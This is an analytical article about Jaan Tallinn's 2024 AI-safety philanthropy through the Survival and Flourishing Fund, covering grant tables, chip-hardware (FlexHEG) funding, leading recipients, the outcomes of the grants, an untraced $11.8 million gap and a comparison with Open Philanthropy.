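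Four Recommenders evaluated the applications through the S-Process and advised Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, a co-founder of the drug-discovery company Recursion. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the round was expected to distribute $4.1 million, slightly above its estimate of $1 million to $4 million. The totals in the last row are sums of the listed grants.

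| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | — | $135,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | — | $96,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | — | $17,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | — | $85,000 |
| University of Southern California | — | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | — | $254,000 | $17,000 |
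| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | — | $209,000 | $24,000 |
| Mila | — | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | — | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |

Tallinn funded only companies, while the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, funded only universities and nonprofits. The reason may be legal, because a US charity can usually give to other charities and universities more easily than to companies. The institute's *2024 Grants* also mentions its part in the round.

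Tallinn also funded FlexHEG prototypes through the Initiative Committee, giving $500,000 to the company Saturn Data, $200,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and the two listed amounts of $100,000 each to Lagerros. This $900,000 brings his listed 2024 spending on the technology to $3.6 million, about 7% of his total for the year.

### Progress since the grants

Public results from the funded teams are hard to find, although the 12 months that SFF allowed for prototypes ran out around the end of 2025. In SFF's main 2026 round, TamperSec won a further $274,000 from Tallinn and $324,000 from Moskovitz for hardware that helps verify the use of AI and protect model weights. These grants suggest that evaluators still saw promise in the company, but they are weak evidence that a FlexHEG works.

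Developers have made more visible progress with security features that chips already have. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a pilot project used these features to evaluate Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model privately. A 2024 demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used the much older and smaller GPT-2 as a stand-in for a leading model. The pilot put the computing overhead below 5%, based on Nvidia's measurements, and found that legal agreements and code review were a greater burden.

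The pilot was still far from what rival states would need. It ran on a single chip, and outsiders can't reproduce it. Google's services also signed and checked the proof of what had run, so anyone relying on the result has to trust Google. FlexHEGs are supposed to remove the need for that trust by using an open design that every party can examine.

Tallinn has also backed inspections by people, promising at least $5 million for SFC's prize for security checks between leading AI companies. An independent, non-governmental auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival company as a contractor to supply experts and computing power, and the company under inspection would have to agree to it (杨, 2026, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*).

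## Who received the most, and how much of the $51 million can be traced

In 2024, Tallinn's listed grants through the main round, the Initiative Committee and the chip-hardware round came to $39.2 million, shared among 97 recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists grants by round, so an organisation's money can be spread over several entries. The table combines the entries for each recipient of at least $1 million from him. The totals here and below are sums of SFF's entries and exclude other donors' grants.

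| Recipient | What it does | Main round | Initiative Committee | Chip round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Safety research and training; the Action Fund lobbies on AI law | $2.77M | $2.30M | — | $5.07M |
| Mila | AI research institute in Montreal | — | $4.00M | — | $4.00M |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley | $0.51M | $1.92M | — | $2.43M |
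| Earendil | Company working on security and standards for AI chips | — | — | $1.23M | $1.23M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors and makes grants | $0.52M | $0.70M | — | $1.22M |
| HitRecord | Media company with an AI safety project | — | $1.20M | — | $1.20M |
| Amodo Design | Engineering company prototyping chip-security devices | — | — | $1.09M | $1.09M |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British think tank on extreme risks | $1.08M | — | — | $1.08M |
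| Safe AI Forum | Runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, between Chinese and Western scientists | $0.58M | $0.50M | — | $1.08M |
| Signal Foundation | Develops an encrypted messaging app | — | $1.00M | — | $1.00M |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Tests ways to give the public a say in AI development | — | $1.00M | — | $1.00M |

These eleven recipients received $20.4 million, or 52% of the money. The other 86 averaged about $218,000 each. Only five of the eleven appear in the main round, so anyone who judges Tallinn's priorities by that round will miss Mila, his second-largest recipient.

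Tallinn sits on the board of the largest recipient, the Center for AI Safety, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of him as one of its own directors. The profile is undated, so he may not have been on the center's board when he made the 2024 grants. A charity's directors have no share in its profits, and the main round's evaluators also recommended $2.56 million for the center and its Action Fund in the Main Track alone. The other $2.3 million came through the Initiative Committee, and is a weaker sign of outside approval because Tallinn takes part in the committee's discussions.

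### What kinds of work he funded

SFF describes nearly all the grants as "general support", so any division by type of work is a judgement. The table below puts each grant in one group, based on its stated purpose where SFF gives a specific one and otherwise on the recipient's main activity.

| Type of work | Amount | Share | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI, mostly technical | $13.0M | 33% | Mila, Center for AI Safety |
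| Policy and advocacy | $11.6M | 30% | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Field-building and public communication | $7.6M | 19% | Lightcone Infrastructure, Longview Philanthropy |
| Chip hardware | $3.6M | 9% | Earendil, Amodo Design |
| Biosecurity | $0.5M | 1% | SecureBio, SecureDNA |
| Other | $2.8M | 7% | Signal Foundation, Rootclaim |

The order of the top two groups, research and policy, depends on how grants are classified. The Center for AI Safety does research, trains researchers and speaks to the public, and its $2.1 million of general support counts here as research. Counting it as advocacy would put policy ahead, at $13.8 million against $10.9 million. The research group also includes about $2.2 million for forecasting, economics and philosophy, such as $400,000 for the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford. Almost a third of the group's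 total is a single grant to Mila.

The main round put about 41% of its money into policy and advocacy, compared with about 21% for the Initiative Committee, partly because of the size of Mila's grant. The committee also spent more on communication, through HitRecord and Lightcone.

The three biosecurity grants, to SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity, total only $460,000, less than Tallinn gave to the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists.

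### What came of the grants

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, which received $505,000 in the main round, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon outperform people at almost everything. In a comment under Tallinn's 2024 overview, someone apparently from the project thanked him and said it "got off the ground in significant part thanks to you".

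That is good evidence that the money was useful, but weaker evidence that *AI 2027* would not have existed without it, because a grateful grantee rarely knows what other donors would have done. Part of the money came early, as a Speculation Grant, and early money is usually the hardest for a new organisation to find, which makes it more likely that the project depended on Tallinn. But a case that seemed so clear to Mowshowitz may have been clear to other donors as well.

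Tallinn has since given the project much more. It received $1.54 million, plus up to $500,000 in matching money, in SFF's 2025 round and $1.31 million in the 2026 round.

Lightcone is a better test of whether a recipient could have managed without Tallinn, because it has written publicly about its finances. At the end of 2024, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, it asked readers for about $3 million to keep LessWrong and Lighthaven going for another year. It said that changes among its funders meant it needed wider support than in any previous year. Tallinn's 2024 grants for Lightcone's general work, excluding $200,000 for chip prototypes, came to $2.23 million, about three-quarters of what it was asking for, so losing them would probably have forced large cuts. Lightcone had reason to stress its need while raising money, but other donors were clearly not eager to replace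 him.

In SFF's 2026 round, Moskovitz gave Lightcone $3.01 million, while Tallinn gave $178,000 and up to $493,000 more in what is probably a matching pledge. Tallinn's money may therefore have mattered most by keeping Lightcone running until another large donor was willing to fund it. He also supported Lightcone with a mortgage on Lighthaven that covered part of the renovation cost.

Lightcone Infrastructure reports that about $500,000 of one year's funding supported Lighthaven, which hosted more than 35 programmes and large events with many thousands of attendees. These figures measure activity, not how much the events reduced the risk from AI, which is much harder to determine.

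The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $2.62 million from Tallinn in 2024, all of it for general support. That year it co-sponsored a California bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess their models' risks before deploying them. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Because Tallinn's money was for general support, how much of it went toward the bill is unknown. The bill also had other sponsors, so its progress through the legislature can't be credited to one donor.

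Even where SFF names a project, it can be hard to tell what Tallinn's money achieved. In 2024 he gave $613,000 to the Topos Institute, which applies a branch of abstract mathematics to software and science. That included $300,000 to develop a modelling tool called CatColab. But the institute's *Supporters* lists five other major donors besides him, and grants from the US National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA. With that many backers, the institute might have built the tool without his money, perhaps more slowly.

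### The missing $12 million

The three lists account for a little over three-quarters of the total that Tallinn reported:

$19.86M (main round) + $16.61M (Initiative Committee) + $2.70M (chip round) = $39.17M

$51M − $39.17M ≈ $11.8M

Because he rounded his total to the nearest million, the gap could be anywhere from $11.3 million to $12.3 million. Some of it is probably direct giving, meaning grants he made without SFF. Other things could also explain part of the gap, and a few possibilities would make the true gap larger.

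Timing is one possible explanation. SFF recommended grants in late 2023 that may have been paid in 2024, and Tallinn might have counted them in the later year. There is some evidence against this. In a comment on *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), a reader copied the ten largest gifts from Tallinn's own donation list for 2023. One was $909,000 to the Center for AI Safety, exactly the amount SFF lists for the center in its second round of that year. So Tallinn counted at least this grant in the year of its round, though grants from the same round that took longer to pay could still have been counted in 2024.

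The list may also be missing entries. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the main round's results, it said that it was listing "most" of the recommendations and might add more. The grants now on the list add up to $19.86 million, the same as the announced total, which leaves little room for missing recommendations. This match doesn't rule out missing Speculation Grants to applicants that the evaluators later turned down. Mowshowitz's account implies at least 30 of these, each worth $10,000 or more, for a total of at least $300,000. SFF has not announced a total for the Initiative Committee, so a large omission there would be easy to overlook.

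Other uncertainties could mean the traced total is too high. SFF warned that some main-round grants might never happen if Tallinn found them too difficult to complete. It still lists $134,000 for the Center for Law and AI Risk as "pledged", with no charity named to receive it. The possible double entry for Lagerros would account for another $100,000.

The gap also depends on what counts as an endpoint grant. Longview Philanthropy, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Manifund, which together received $1.84 million, all pass money on to others. Tallinn counted such grants in 2021, with some doubts. If he was stricter in 2024, the $51 million excludes some of the $39.17 million. Removing all of these doubtful amounts would raise the gap to nearly $14 million.

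Tallinn's gifts from the year before are the best evidence that much of the gap is direct giving. Four of the ten gifts that the reader copied out were for round sums: $2.8 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, and $1 million each to Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Meridian Prime. The S-Process rarely produces such round numbers. Its three largest grants in 2024 were $1,621,000, $1,146,000 and $1,083,000. Tallinn therefore probably made the four gifts, worth $5.8 million in total, outside SFF's evaluation rounds. If he gave this way on a larger scale in 2024, that would explain most of the gap.

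This is still a guess about 2024 based on 2023. Matching the dated gifts on Tallinn's philanthropy page against SFF's entries would settle the question. Until someone does that, the $11.8 million is best described as unexplained.

### Next to Open Philanthropy

One reader of the 2024 overview told Tallinn that he had funded a huge part, perhaps a majority, of the "quality-adjusted" attempts to avert doom. Another large donor, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), has funded work on AI risk since 2015. It draws mostly on Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

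Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on projects to build better tests of what AI agents can do, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by Berger (2025), the organization's chief executive. This one line of work received about half as much as Tallinn gave in total that year, and almost twice as much as his listed grants for research on AI. Open Philanthropy also paid for AI policy work, courses, career support and research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

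Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024, though most of its causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, are unrelated to AI. Tallinn instead relied on part-time evaluators and a small committee, which costs less but leaves far less time to follow up on grants.

Tallinn and Open Philanthropy share some recipients, including MATS Research and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. In 2024, Tallinn gave MATS $639,000 and Epoch AI $600,000. Berger says MATS trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year. A programme of that size with a much richer backer would probably have survived without Tallinn, so his money more likely paid for extra places or greater financial security. His grants probably made more difference to organisations that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund, but neither funder's figures show how many of those there were.

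### Where the money went

About 70% of the $39.2 million went to organisations based mainly in the United States. This is an estimate, because several recipients work across borders and SFF's list gives no locations. A grant can also go through a charity in another country, as when the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience received its grant through Founders Pledge, Inc., an American charity.

Most of the rest went to Canada and Britain. Mila received the entire Canadian share, $4 million, and British groups received around $5 million, counting Longview, which is based mainly in London. Continental Europe received much less, and the largest recipient there was the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, with $364,000.

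Tallinn's explanation is that the opportunities and his early collaborators were mostly in the Bay Area, and he said the same reasoning applied to his investments. The explanation fits the grants to Lightcone and the Center for AI Safety, which are both based there. It is less helpful for the Initiative Committee's grants, which aren't limited to people Tallinn met years ago. The committee's largest grant went outside the United States, but most of its others went to American organisations.

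None of the 2024 recipients appears to be Estonian. In SFF's 2026 round, Tallinn gave $4,000 toward a mathematics conference through Tallinn University of Technology.
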